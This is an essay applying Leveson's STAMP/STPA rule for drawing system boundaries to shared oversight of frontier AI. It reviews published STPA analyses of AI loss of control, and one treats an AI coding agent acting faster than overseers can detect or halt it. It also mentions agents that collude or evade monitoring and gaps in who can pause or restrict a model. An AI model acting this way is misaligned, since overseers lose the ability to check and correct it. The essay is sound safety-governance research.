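# Leveson's Rule for Drawing System Boundaries and Its Fit to AI Oversight by Many Bodies

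## Leveson's rule for where a system ends

A system boundary is the line an analyst draws between the thing under study and its surroundings. Safety engineers draw it early because it determines which dangers they will try to design out and which they will take as given. Under the rule proposed by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the system includes whatever its designer has some control over, and the rest is environment. Her examples are chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft, which usually have an identifiable designer. The rule is harder to apply to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because several organisations oversee them and none of those organisations designed the oversight as a whole.

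Leveson's rule comes out of a theory of why accidents happen, and the theory explains why control matters so much to her.

### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure bursts the tank, and the fragments injure someone. To prevent the accident, the engineer breaks the chain with a stronger part, a spare part or a barrier. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson accepted that this works for fairly simple systems whose physical parts break, but objected that it misses accidents in which every part does exactly what its designers intended.

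One of her cases is a batch chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that removed heat from the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. Once, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the settings. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the reactor's contents escaped into the atmosphere. No component had failed, and the software had met its specification.

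Leveson built her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on cases like this one. It treats safety as a property of a whole system that arises from how the parts interact, so inspecting one valve cannot show whether a plant is safe. In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep its behaviour within the limits that safety requires, called safety constraints. Controls can fail because of a broken part, a flawed instruction, a late warning or a badly run organisation.

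A controller is a person, organisation or machine that acts on a process to keep it within its constraints and receives feedback about the result. It also needs a model of the process's current state and how that state can change. Many accidents happen when this model is wrong. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival, registered noise from the unfolding landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

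In Leveson's theory, "control" includes fences, maintenance procedures, regulations, insurance policies and a company's self-interest. Control does not require obedience, since pilots sometimes disregard air traffic controllers and may be right to. A control structure is a diagram that places each controller above the thing it controls, with actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. Leveson has drawn these diagrams for entire industries, from the legislature at the top to the machinery at the bottom.

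### STPA on one small control loop

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method engineers use to apply STAMP before an accident happens. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe its four steps in a handbook for practitioners. The English reactor is a small enough example to illustrate all four.

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, and the system's boundary. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, damage, pollution or a leak of sensitive data. For the reactor, the losses might be injury to people nearby and air pollution. The hazard is that the reactor's contents escape. The analyst reverses the hazard to get a constraint, that the contents must stay in the reactor. The analyst can add a fallback constraint that if the contents do escape, someone must detect the escape and limit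 the harm.

The control structure comes next, with the computer above the reactor. The computer's control actions are opening or closing the catalyst valve and raising or lowering the water flow, and its feedback is the sensor readings.

The analyst then looks for circumstances in which each control action would lead to the hazard. Leveson and Thomas say this can happen in only four ways, and they call the list provably complete.

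| How a control action becomes unsafe | An example in the reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The computer adds catalyst and does not raise the water flow |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The computer opens the catalyst valve while the water valve is closed |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The computer raises the water flow only after the reactor has begun to overheat |
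| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The computer cuts the water while the reaction is still giving off heat |

Each entry must include the circumstances, because opening the catalyst valve is a normal part of running the plant and becomes unsafe only when too little water is running. Inverting an entry gives a constraint on the computer, for example that the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open.

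The last step is to explain how an unsafe control action could occur. The handbook calls these explanations loss scenarios. The actual accident is one example. The instruction to freeze every setting was reasonable for most faults but dangerous in the short interval between adding catalyst and increasing the water flow. The same outcome could also have followed if a temperature sensor had reported late, if the water valve had stuck after a correct command, or if the computer had treated the water as flowing because it had sent the order to open the valve. Analysts can use these scenarios to identify remedies. Designers could rewrite the instruction or fit a mechanical interlock that keeps the catalyst valve shut while the water valve is closed. Some water was running in the real accident, so an interlock would have had to respond to the flow rate to prevent it.

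The analysis covers only the reactor. It leaves out who lived downwind and whether anyone had a plan to warn them, because the boundary the analyst drew at the start excludes those questions.

### Hazard, environment and loss

The fullest account of the boundary is by Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, and it rests on a relation that she writes almost as an equation:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

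Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case environmental conditions. The environment is whatever lies outside the boundary but can affect whether a hazard becomes a loss. The plus sign means that the hazard and the environmental conditions must both be present. A cloud of toxic gas causes a loss only if people or structures are in its way, and the weather affects whether it reaches them. If a release harms nobody, Leveson calls it an incident, not an accident, but the hazard still existed.

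Leveson's use of "hazard" differs from everyday usage and from usage in some industries. People in aviation often call a mountain in the flight path a hazard, but for Leveson the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain, because designers can influence that distance but can't move the mountain. She also rejects the common definition of a hazard as anything with the potential to do harm. By that definition, every aeroplane in the air is in a hazardous state, and the only way to avoid it would be to ground them all. For her, a hazard must be a state the system should never be in, such as two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation.

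The words "worst environmental conditions" mean that designers cannot rely on favourable conditions outside the system boundary. They must prevent a leak from a plant as though the wind were blowing towards a town, even if it happens to be blowing out to sea. Leaving something outside the boundary means only that the designers will not try to change it.

### The rule and its two wordings

Leveson writes that a system is an abstraction and that the person defining it can draw its boundaries anywhere. Where they fall determines which conditions count as part of the hazard and which count as part of the environment. Because the choice is arbitrary, she recommends the most useful boundary, one that includes the conditions behind an accident "over which the system designer has some control". She reasons that if we expect designers to eliminate hazards, the hazards have to be things their designs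 can affect.

Seven years later, Leveson and Thomas restated the rule with small changes. They advise that, for engineering purposes, the most useful boundary includes "the parts of the system over which the system designers have some control". Safety engineering aims to eliminate hazards or reduce their effects, so the people doing it need some control over them.

Both versions of the rule concern where it is useful to draw a boundary for a given purpose, not where systems really end. The handbook gives the example of an airport, which is a way of getting somewhere else to a traveller, a source of revenue and jobs to a local government, a place to load and unload to an airline, and a stream of customers to a shopkeeper. Each would include different components in the system, and none would be mistaken. Leveson's purpose is to help designers prevent losses. A court assigning blame, or a parliament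 checking its laws for gaps, has a different purpose and would need a further argument for adopting her boundary.

The threshold is also low, because "some control" can be partial or shared. Leveson says that the designer of a collision-avoidance device has control, at least in theory, over the separation between aircraft. The device works mainly by advising pilots, who may not respond, but separation still goes inside the boundary. Poor visibility and an inattentive pilot stay outside it, because other parts of the air transport system deal with them.

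The two wordings are close, but Leveson's 2011 wording starts with the accident and the 2018 wording starts with the parts of the system. Under the 2011 wording, the analyst lists the conditions that could contribute to the accident and keeps those the designer can affect, so the boundary may differ from one loss to another. The 2018 wording is slightly circular, because an analyst who already knew the parts would hardly need to look for the boundary. The older wording is the better guide for an unfamiliar case.

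The book and the handbook also describe the environment differently. In the book, it contains aspects of an accident over which the designer or operator has no control. In the handbook, the designer or operator may have "only partial control or no control at all" over it. Partial control is hard to distinguish from some control, so something a designer can influence a little might fall inside or outside the system. An appendix to the handbook draws the boundary more strictly, between what the designers control and what they assume and do not control, with no mention of degrees. The ambiguity matters little for the handbook's own example, a nuclear power plant. Engineers can control a release of radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind and usually cannot control where the nearby city is. When most of the items are things that somebody controls in part, the answer starts to depend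 on the wording.

### The chemical plant

Leveson illustrates the rule with a chemical plant that has people living around it. She draws the boundary around the plant and defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals from it, because the plant's designers can control whether toxic chemicals get out. The death or injury of residents is the loss rather than the hazard, and much of what leads to it is outside the control of the people who design and run the plant. This includes the speed and direction of the wind, where people live, and how well the community has prepared for an emergency, which may be up to the local or state government.

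Moving the system boundary changes how the same accident is described. Leveson states the hazard only for the plant. The entries below for the reactor and the district extend her example.

| Boundary | Hazard | Who must act | Remedies in view | Left as environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor and its computer | The reactor overheats | Control and software engineers | An interlock, a better instruction for faults | The rest of the plant, the residents, the wind |
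| The plant | Chemicals escape from the plant | Plant designers and operators | Everything above, plus changes to any other part of the plant | The residents, emergency planning, the wind |
| The plant and its district | Chemicals escape while unprotected people live nearby | Plant designers and operators, local or state government | Everything above, plus zoning, evacuation and medical treatment | The wind |

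The wind is in the last column of every row because nobody designs it, and widening the boundary never brings it inside the system. Housing is part of the environment for the plant's designers, but part of the system for a government with zoning powers. So whether something counts as environment depends as much on who draws the boundary as on the thing itself.

The wider boundary adds hazards to consider, people who have to act and remedies to choose from. Leveson thinks someone should always do the wider analysis, because a narrower one can miss the cheapest remedy. Suppose a hazard arises when a spacecraft is launched. Engineers might control it through the spacecraft's design, the launch site, the launch procedures, the launch control system or some mixture of these. If they look only at the spacecraft, they have to make every compromise in its design, and the result may be worse than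 a modest change to the procedures would have been.

This can get worse over time. A company may build a dangerous plant far from any town, and over the years people move closer, to be near their jobs or because the land is cheap. The plant's own analysis does not change, because the designers were always supposed to prevent a release as if people lived next door. But the risk of death has risen, and the analysis left out the obvious precaution of preventing homes from being built nearby because it covered only the plant itself.

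Under Leveson's rule, people on either side of the boundary around the plant can have related and even overlapping responsibilities. Leveson expects the plant's designers to give the authorities the information they need to plan for emergencies, even though the designers are not responsible for the planning. The designers and a government regulator may also both worry about the same feature of the plant that could cause a leak, with the designers responsible for creating a safe design and the regulator perhaps limited to approvals and inspections.

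### Systems inside larger systems

If designers answer only for what they control, someone else must be responsible for the remaining hazards. For Leveson, any system can be a component of a larger one, and those in charge of the larger system control the larger hazards. A reactor is part of a plant, for example, and the plant is part of a district with a government. The definition of a system is recursive, so it applies unchanged at every level.

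Leveson writes that once the boundaries are set, designers can be responsible only for the factors in an accident that they can control. She says these include factors that designers of the encompassing system have passed down to them as safety requirements.

An automatic door shows why the instructions from above are necessary. Someone who studies the door alone will find one obvious hazard, that it can close on a person. In a building, the door could also trap people in a fire, so it should open on request. On a train, opening on request is dangerous because the train may be moving. The door must stay shut until the train has stopped at a platform, but it must open anywhere if passengers need to evacuate. Studying the door alone would not reveal the hazards of the train. Leveson concludes that analysts have to identify hazards from the top down, starting with the encompassing system, because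 safety is not a property of components.

The need for a higher level is clearest when two controllers act on the same thing. Air traffic controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart, and so does TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system that advises pilots directly. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the ground controller and TCAS gave the pilots conflicting advice. Each was doing a job that Leveson's rule would put inside that controller's own boundary. The rules did not adequately settle which one prevailed, and neither the designer of TCAS nor the ground service could have settled it alone. Leveson's remedy is to resolve such conflicts at a higher level, for instance by mandating how a pilot must choose between two advisories, and to pass the decision down as a constraint on both controllers.

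The limit on responsibility is fair to the plant's designers as long as a level above them handles what they leave out. They can safely leave out zoning if a council is responsible for it. If there is no such council, or if the council believes the plant is handling zoning, the limit still excuses the designers and nobody is responsible for the hazard. Leveson's rule relies on a higher level but does not create one.

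### A designer, and a designer above

As Leveson states it, the rule thus assumes that an analyst can identify the system's designer, since the designer's control determines the boundary. It also assumes that there is a higher designer who controls the larger hazards and can hand requirements down.

Leveson grants that social systems may have evolved without purposeful design. But she argues that any effort to improve such a system amounts to redesigning it, so the engineer's approach applies from then on, whether the thing to control is a chemical process, the safety of food or risk in the financial system. This is a sensible reply to the view that safety engineering applies only to machinery, but it helps less with deciding where a system ends. It replaces the question of who designed the system with the question of who can redesign it, and if several bodies can each change a part, the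 rule gives each of them a different boundary.

The later handbook is more cautious. Leveson and Thomas describe systems theory, the body of ideas behind STAMP, as best suited to systems that people design and whose changes they control. They think complexity theory fits better for natural systems and for social systems that nobody designed, such as communities. Complexity theory is a related field that studies how order arises among independent agents without a plan. They still say that engineers can apply the idea of control to organisations. A company or a hospital, for example, has managers who can assign duties and demand reports. The open question is how to treat a group of organisations when each one was designed but the group as a whole was not.

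Oversight of frontier AI is an arrangement of that kind. It is shared among the developers that train the models, regulators in more than one country, outside evaluators that test the models or investigate incidents, and civil society groups that watch all of them and press for changes. Each has designed something, whether a model and its safeguards, a body of rules, a set of tests or a campaign. If each drew a boundary around what it has some control over, the boundaries would differ, and every body would place some of the others in its environment. There is also no obvious level above them. A national legislature may come close within its own borders, but the models and companies operate across borders, and no one has the authority to settle disagreements between a developer in one country, a regulator in another and an independent evaluator. Scholars of governance call such arrangements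 polycentric, meaning that they have several centres of decision and no single top. The plant's designers could leave the houses to the council because a council existed, but a developer that leaves a hazard to "the regulator", or an evaluator that leaves it to "the developer", may be relying on a body whose own boundary leaves that hazard out.

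## The view that each organisation should model what it controls

The simplest way to use Leveson's rule for AI oversight is for each organisation to apply it separately. A developer would analyse its own company, a regulator its own powers and inspections, and an evaluator its own tests. Each would treat the others as part of its environment. On this narrow reading, the "designer" in the rule is whoever runs the organisation doing the analysis.

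### Requirements that somebody can carry out

The argument for the narrow reading is that STPA is meant to produce requirements for particular people or machines. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas accordingly advises analysts to write hazards in terms of factors that the system's designers and operators can control or manage.

A developer that ignores this advice might list as a hazard that a rival releases an untested model. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint that rivals must test their models before release, which nobody at the company can enforce. The later steps of STPA don't help either, because the company has no control action over the rival's release and gets no feedback from the rival's tests, which leaves the analyst no control loop to examine. If the hazard is instead that the company itself releases an untested model, people at the company can enforce the constraint.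 The analyst can then ask who approves releases, how approval could come too early, and why the approver might wrongly believe that the model had passed its tests.

An organisation also knows its own procedures far better than anyone else's. A developer that tried to model a regulator would have to guess how the regulator's staff divide their work, which reports they read and how quickly they act. Including these guesses might make the developer's diagram less reliable, even if it looked more complete.

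The narrow reading restricts hazards but not losses. The handbook allows losses that involve parts of the environment the designer does not directly control, such as the residents' deaths in Leveson's chemical plant example. So a developer that draws the boundary around its own company can still count the deaths of people outside it as losses, and has to prevent any company states that could lead to them.

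### Assuming the worst of everyone outside

Under Leveson's worst-case assumption, a developer that draws a narrow boundary still has to account for everyone outside it. If regulators and rivals belong to the environment, the developer has to plan as though they will behave as badly as they might.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and a government institute plans to test it for dangerous abilities. An analyst who puts the institute inside the system boundary can give it a duty to test the model and count that test as a safety control. The developer might then do less testing of its own. An analyst who leaves the institute outside must assume that it starts late, tests the wrong version or never tests. The developer then has to find any dangerous ability itself or hold the model back.

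Moving the regulator out of the system should therefore make the developer's plan more cautious. Any state of the company that leads to a loss despite a competent regulator will also lead to a loss with an incompetent one, as will some other states, so the developer's list of hazards can grow but not shrink.

The argument is more complicated when applied to rivals. A developer that assumes the worst of them cannot rely on restraint across the industry, for example by supposing that a customer it turns away will find no other supplier. But it could also use this assumption as an excuse, concluding that holding back its own dangerous model protects nobody if a rival will release one anyway. Leveson's method rules out this conclusion because it treats a hazard as a state the system should never enter, whatever happens outside the system. A plant's operator must prevent leaks even if the plant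 next door leaks. A company that instead weighs each hazard against the cost of preventing it could still reach that conclusion. Assuming the worst of rivals therefore makes a developer more cautious only if the developer also follows the rest of the method.

It is also unclear how bad the worst case should be. Engineers can use weather records to decide how strong a wind to plan for, but there is no comparable record of how regulators of frontier AI or rival developers behave. Someone inside the company has to choose which failures to assume. If they assume every conceivable failure, no release will look safe, and if they assume only mild ones, the extra caution disappears.

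### Where three AI analyses drew the line

Researchers who have applied STPA to AI have had to draw their own system boundaries. The earliest of three such analyses, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), examines whether the method works for AI products and what changes it needs. It applies STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

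They place the boundary around the parts of a system where "designers, developers, engineers, or automated agents" could have some control. For example, a company repairing a roof can put up fences on that roof but not on the house next door. For each AI system they drew three boundaries, around stages such as collecting data, building the model and using it. They based these boundaries on where the people involved said they had meaningful control. Developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what a model learns from them, so a boundary around the model alone would have been of little use.

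Their work on image generators supports the narrow reading. A boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to the creation and distribution of one output, such as a storyboard. At that scale, the hazard of spreading false or harmful content can be controlled through the prompts an artist enters, the filters on the images and the decision to publish.

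Adding automated agents to the list of designers causes a difficulty, though. The insulin algorithm controls the dose while it is running, and recognising this helps the analyst find hazards in its decisions. But the algorithm cannot redesign itself to meet a requirement, so the requirement has to go to its developers. The party with control during operation is then not the party that must act on the analysis.

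Rismani and colleagues left governance mechanisms, inside or outside the company, largely out of focus. They argue that drawing several small boundaries need not obscure the whole system, because control actions and feedback connect them and a hazard in one can lead to a loss in another. That works when the same researchers draw all the boundaries and the links between them. If a developer and a regulator each draw their own, perhaps no one will be responsible for the links between the two diagrams.

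Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* for a different purpose, to provide a common vocabulary for the ways people can lose control of AI systems and prompts to help safety staff find such cases in their own systems. The paper models one basic loop, in which people oversee a process that contains an AI system, and covers only the period when the system is in operation.

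They kept the scope narrow by starting with a simple arrangement that recurs inside many larger ones, so that analysts with more complicated systems could reuse the results. They set aside the layers of management and regulation above the people in the loop, except where those layers affect the safety constraints that the people apply. They also set aside interactions between separate AI systems, and they list systems with no single controller among the cases they have not fully addressed. Oversight of frontier AI as a whole has no single controller, so their loop can describe parts of it but not all of it.

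The third analysis applies most directly to frontier developers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether methods like STPA can find risks that tests of a model miss. It studies a generic company whose staff use an AI agent to write and run code on the company's own systems. It defines loss of control as a situation where people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

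They draw the boundary around the developer's organisation and treat society as a higher-level stakeholder affected by the developer's outputs. If a model is stolen, for instance, the company loses intellectual property, and society may face uncontrolled spread of the technology. They concede that describing losses from the developer's side appears to understate the stakes, but argue that mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". This applies the main argument for the narrow reading to a frontier developer.

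### Missing names in the published record

Carlucci and colleagues found governance problems even within their narrow boundary, since much governance happens inside a company. They used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA for systems that exist only as a description. The analyst checks whether the description gives every control loop a controller and feedback, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers' duties fit together.

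Frontier developers do not publish such a description. The researchers therefore compiled one for their generic company from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developers' reports on their models, and laws in force. They recorded each control relationship as a row giving the controller, its action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. Where the documents did not cover a matter of governance, the researchers marked the entry as absent rather than guess.

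This model of the company has 21 rows, and checking it for completeness and consistency produced about 50 items. The documents describe in some detail how day-to-day rules are monitored and enforced, but give much less detail about who sets policy and who coordinates the work. For four of the control actions, they didn't name anyone to carry them out.

| Control action | What the public documents establish | What they leave open |
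|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use | The model's access can expand over time | Who owns the policy, and how that person learns of problems |
| Assess catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and write quarterly summaries | California law requires both | Who does this, and on what feedback |
| Pause, restrict or reroute use of a model when confidence in it drops | The company has some ability to do so, for example by switching to a weaker, trusted model | Who decides, and on what feedback |
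| Report safety incidents to the regulator | California law sets a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Who sends the report, and in how much detail |

Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that these jobs go undone, since a company may have assigned each one without saying so publicly. They still count the lack of public information as a finding, especially for the risk assessment and the summaries, because outsiders should be able to verify that the company is meeting its legal duties.

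The documents describe four mechanisms that enforce limits on what the agent may do, but not who writes the policy that each one enforces. Reviewers check changes one at a time, so no one clearly has the job of noticing when many small, reasonable exceptions add up to a loose policy. The researchers used another method to model how this drift could happen as exceptions accumulate and the volume of work grows, but they had no operational data to show whether it does happen.

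Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents allow an executive-level safety officer to expand a model's deployment, by approving temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but name no counterpart with the authority to contract it. Another row of their own model complicates this finding, because it gives the same officer decisions on scaling, including whether to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The finding is most convincing for models already in use. The officer can limit a deployment when a decision comes up, but the documents name nobody who must pull a model back if confidence in it drops later. The documents also specify no feedback to the officer for either kind of decision.

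The narrow boundary works well for these gaps, because a developer could fix every one by appointing someone or by publishing the name of a post that already exists. It works less well for the row on reporting incidents. None of the 15 controllers in the model is a regulator, so the analyst can ask who sends the report, but not whether the recipient reads it and acts.

### A developer that picks its own duties

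The most serious objection to the narrow reading is that a developer chooses its duties when it chooses its boundary. Leveson relies on the larger system to assign the remaining duties. If no one has authority over that system, the developer will receive few requirements from it, and its duties will depend almost entirely on its own judgement about what it controls.

The analysis by Carlucci and colleagues shows how far the narrowing can go, even when the analysts have no interest in protecting a company. The handbook lists users, customers and operators among possible stakeholders, and says that management, regulations or customers may define the losses. Carlucci and colleagues take the stakeholders to be frontier developers and their executives. Their six losses are the loss of intellectual property, integrity on ethics and safety policy, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal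 standing, and human control over the company's own infrastructure or code. Injury to the public is not on the list, and could enter the analysis only through its effect on something like reputation or legal standing.

Leveson's rule does not require an organisation to narrow its losses along with its hazards. Carlucci and colleagues narrowed both, whereas Leveson kept the residents' deaths as a loss for the plant. Barrett and colleagues followed her more closely in their worked example, an AI agent that monitors chat messages for an intelligence agency. The hazard is that the system fails to identify a bomb threat, and the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, well outside the control loop. A developer could therefore avoid this part of the objection by keeping its boundary and writing a fuller list of losses, though the narrow reading does not require it to.

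Even with a full list of hazards, the developer decides which ones are within its control. It might say that it can't control what customers do with a model, although it writes their contracts and can close their accounts. Under Leveson's threshold of "some control", such cases seem to belong inside the boundary, but the developer applies the threshold to itself and saves money by leaving them out.

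### Whether the analysts assumed the worst

Another objection is that the worst-case argument describes what analysts ought to do, but in practice they may leave an outsider such as the regulator out of the diagram and then forget about it, treating it neither as a controller with duties nor as a source of danger. The three analyses give mixed evidence on this.

Barrett and colleagues come close to the worst-case approach for regulators. They set the regulatory layer aside, but their first loss scenario is one in which its safety constraints are missing or inadequate. They suggest this could happen because AI develops faster than regulation, the rules are too vague to apply, governments disagree about acceptable risk, or no one feels responsible for setting limits. In another scenario, governments relax their rules after a lucky period without accidents, or to gain a competitive advantage.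 An engineer who uses these prompts has to consider that a regulator may fail, but only as one of many possible causes of a loss, not as a condition to assume throughout.

The eight hazards in the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues are all states of the company, such as safeguards that do not match the model's abilities or an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect and stop it. As the worst-case argument requires, none of them depends on a regulator doing its job.

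Carlucci and colleagues treat attackers differently. Their description, compiled from developers' documents, says that the company's security is designed to resist non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, and that nation-states and sophisticated insiders are outside the "design threat model". They took this as a starting assumption without endorsing it. But a hostile state is surely part of the worst-case environment for a company that guards valuable models. Security planners do not plan for attackers outside the threat model, but analysts must still plan for attackers outside the system boundary. If a company confuses the two, it will treat its most dangerous outside attacker as harmless.

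Barrett and colleagues also exclude people who try to subvert the controls, whether inside or outside the system, and AI agents elsewhere that might collude with the one under study. Yet the suspects in their chat-monitoring example would have good reason to evade the monitoring. Rismani and colleagues consider cases where developers receive incomplete or incorrect safety requirements, but they attribute these to poor coordination and short deadlines inside organisations and do not examine the regulations behind the requirements. On this evidence the objection is stronger for hostile outsiders than for negligent ones, because two of the three analyses either allow for a regulator's failure or do not rely on a regulator, while none makes much allowance for deliberate attacks by outsiders.

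### Boundaries that others can check

Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that others can inspect a boundary once it is written down. The handbook tells analysts to document special assumptions, including any losses they explicitly exclude. Rismani and colleagues similarly say that their own version of the method cannot force an analyst to be exhaustive, but that listing the losses as an explicit first step lets other people see what is missing and challenge it. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, list six losses, and readers can see that public injury is not among them.

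Inspection matters more because the method does not produce a single correct answer. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which they say are meant to make judgements "auditable rather than to eliminate them", and they present their results as one defensible application. They also used a language model to suggest loss scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. Rismani and colleagues recommend choosing a deliberately diverse group of analysts and comparing their lists.

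This variation makes an auditor's job harder. If two developers publish different lists of hazards, the companies may differ, or their analysts may have made different choices. The auditor has to check whether the reasons for each choice are sound, because there is no standard answer to compare the analyses with.

The search for missing names shows that outside checking can work. Carlucci and colleagues identified four control actions without a public owner, even though they had no access to any company's internal records. They propose comparing each requirement with other evidence, such as independent research and whistleblowers' accounts, and requesting disclosure of whatever remains unknown. Because some of the answers could help attackers, they recommend that developers publish summary figures and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute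 or a contractor.

The reply is weaker when nobody has to publish a boundary or read one. It also depends on what an auditor can do after comparing boundaries. An auditor who compared a developer's boundary with a regulator's might find a hazard that each had left to the other. The auditor could report it, but unless someone had the authority to assign the hazard to one of them, both organisations could say that their own analysis was sound.

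## The view that one model should cover the whole of society's oversight

Leveson would have analysts start with the larger system and settle who is responsible for each hazard before any organisation draws its own boundary. Otherwise, a developer and a regulator might each leave the same hazard to the other. She recommends this approach for the district around the chemical plant in her example, and she has used it for whole industries. On this wide reading of her rule, the oversight of frontier AI is one system that includes developers, regulators, evaluators and civil society groups.

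### A control structure for an industry

Leveson's general diagram of control in a dangerous, regulated US industry, such as air transport, shows two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a product and one for operating it. Congress and the state legislatures are at the top of both. Regulators, industry associations, user associations, unions, insurers and courts share the level below. Company management is under them, followed by the managers of particular projects or operations, and then the people and machines that run the physical process.

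Legislatures pass laws and get feedback through government reports, public hearings, lobbying and accidents. Regulators and courts issue regulations, certificates, penalties and case law, and they receive incident reports from companies and complaints from whistleblowers. Managers turn these requirements into a company safety policy and give engineers the resources to follow it.

Neither hierarchy can make a product safe alone. An aircraft manufacturer may directly control only development, so it has to tell airlines how it assumed they would use the aircraft, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs over its lifetime. A company that trains an AI model and sells access to it has much the same relationship with the businesses that build on the model.

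In the diagram, a higher level can issue detailed commands, or it can set objectives and let the level below decide how to meet them, so the structure is less authoritarian than it looks. Leveson thinks safety requires an appropriate distribution of responsibility across the system, but not necessarily government regulation. She notes that manufacturers play the major role in aircraft safety, and the certification arm of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks that they have done their work. She prefers that companies take responsibility, because they control the design directly, and wants government to step in when they can't or won't.

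She also expects the upper levels to be slow. Standards can take years to write, and in periods of rapid change the lower levels may have to add to or adapt the controls they receive from above. If so, developers and evaluators of frontier AI would have more responsibility for control than their counterparts in a settled industry, even in a diagram with a legislature at the top.

For a particular hazard, Leveson allows an analyst to concentrate on part of the structure and treat the rest as its environment, provided that someone has first identified the hazards for the whole system and worked downwards. An analyst can therefore end up with a diagram of a single company on either the wide or the narrow reading. On the wide reading, though, the company takes its hazards from an analysis of the whole system instead of writing the list itself.

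### Redesigning what nobody designed

According to Leveson, improving a system that nobody designed means redesigning it. In her procedure, analysts define the hazards, state what the system must do to prevent them, record the existing controls, and look for where those controls fall short.

Her main example is drug safety in the United States. She thinks most people in the industry mean well and respond sensibly to their incentives, but that the best outcomes for each group do not combine to give the best outcome for the public. She compares this to airlines that each choose the best route for their own aircraft, so that all the aircraft arrive at a busy airport at once. Air traffic controllers then hold some back to keep them a safe distance apart.

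For drugs, Leveson begins with two losses. Patients may take a drug that harms them, or they may not get a treatment they need. The second loss makes the problem harder than most in engineering, where doing nothing is usually safe, as when nobody launches a missile. Withholding a drug may lead to deaths. She then sets out the duties of Congress, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug companies, researchers, journals, insurers, doctors and patients. Listing these duties together makes it easier to see, for example, that the FDA office that monitors drugs already on sale can recommend withdrawing one, but only the office that approves new drugs can require it, so the office that approved a drug also decides whether to reverse the approval.

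Leveson remarks that the drug safety structure looks strong as designed but has not always worked. She also says that no single control structure is correct, because what is practical and effective depends on culture and other factors. The few requirements common to all structures are, she says, too general to be much use. The wide view therefore does not require copying aviation's arrangements for AI, but if several structures might work, someone has to choose one.

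### Walkerton

In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from manure on a farm into a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. Stan Koebel, the general manager, and his brother Frank, the foreman, ran the town's water system. They had kept up practices, some of them twenty years old, that included using too little chlorine and falsifying records. On 17 May, a laboratory told Stan Koebel that the town's water samples contained *E. coli*. Health officials asked him about the water several times over the next few days, and he assured them it was fine. On 21 May, the officials advised residents to boil their water, but only about half of them heard the advice that day.

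At the public inquiry, government representatives argued that the Koebels and their utility were solely responsible. Leveson instead draws the boundary around every body that had some control over the water.

| Body | Its part of the control | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial government | Passing laws, funding and overseeing the ministries | Cut the environment ministry's budget by 42%, and closed the public testing laboratories without requiring private ones to report bad results to the authorities |
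| Environment ministry | Approving and inspecting water systems | Found serious problems in 1998 and never scheduled a follow-up inspection |
| Health ministry and local health unit | Warning the public | Had no written procedure for responding to a bad inspection report |
| Elected utility commissioners | Overseeing the water system | Concentrated on finances and took the manager's word |
| Private testing laboratory | Testing samples | Treated results as confidential to its client |
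| The Koebel brothers | Chlorinating the water and measuring the chlorine | Used too little chlorine, falsified records and hid the test results |

The most important missing feedback was the test result. Until 1996, government laboratories tested the water and shared the results with the public agencies as well as the operators. Under a provincial guideline, laboratories were supposed to report unsafe water to the environment ministry and the local medical officer, and this was enough while the government ran the laboratories. The province then closed them without making reporting a legal duty or telling the private laboratories about the guideline. Walkerton changed laboratories in May 2000, and the new one knew of no duty to notify anyone except its client, Stan Koebel.

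The health authorities had foreseen this. In 1996 the local health unit asked the environment ministry's local office to keep passing on bad results, and the office promised to. In 1997 the health ministry asked for a law requiring this, but the environment minister declined because the guideline already covered it. Between January and April 2000, Walkerton's laboratory at the time told the environment ministry five times that it had found bacteria that suggest surface water is getting in. The ministry phoned the utility and accepted its assurances, but did not tell the medical officer, though the law required it to.

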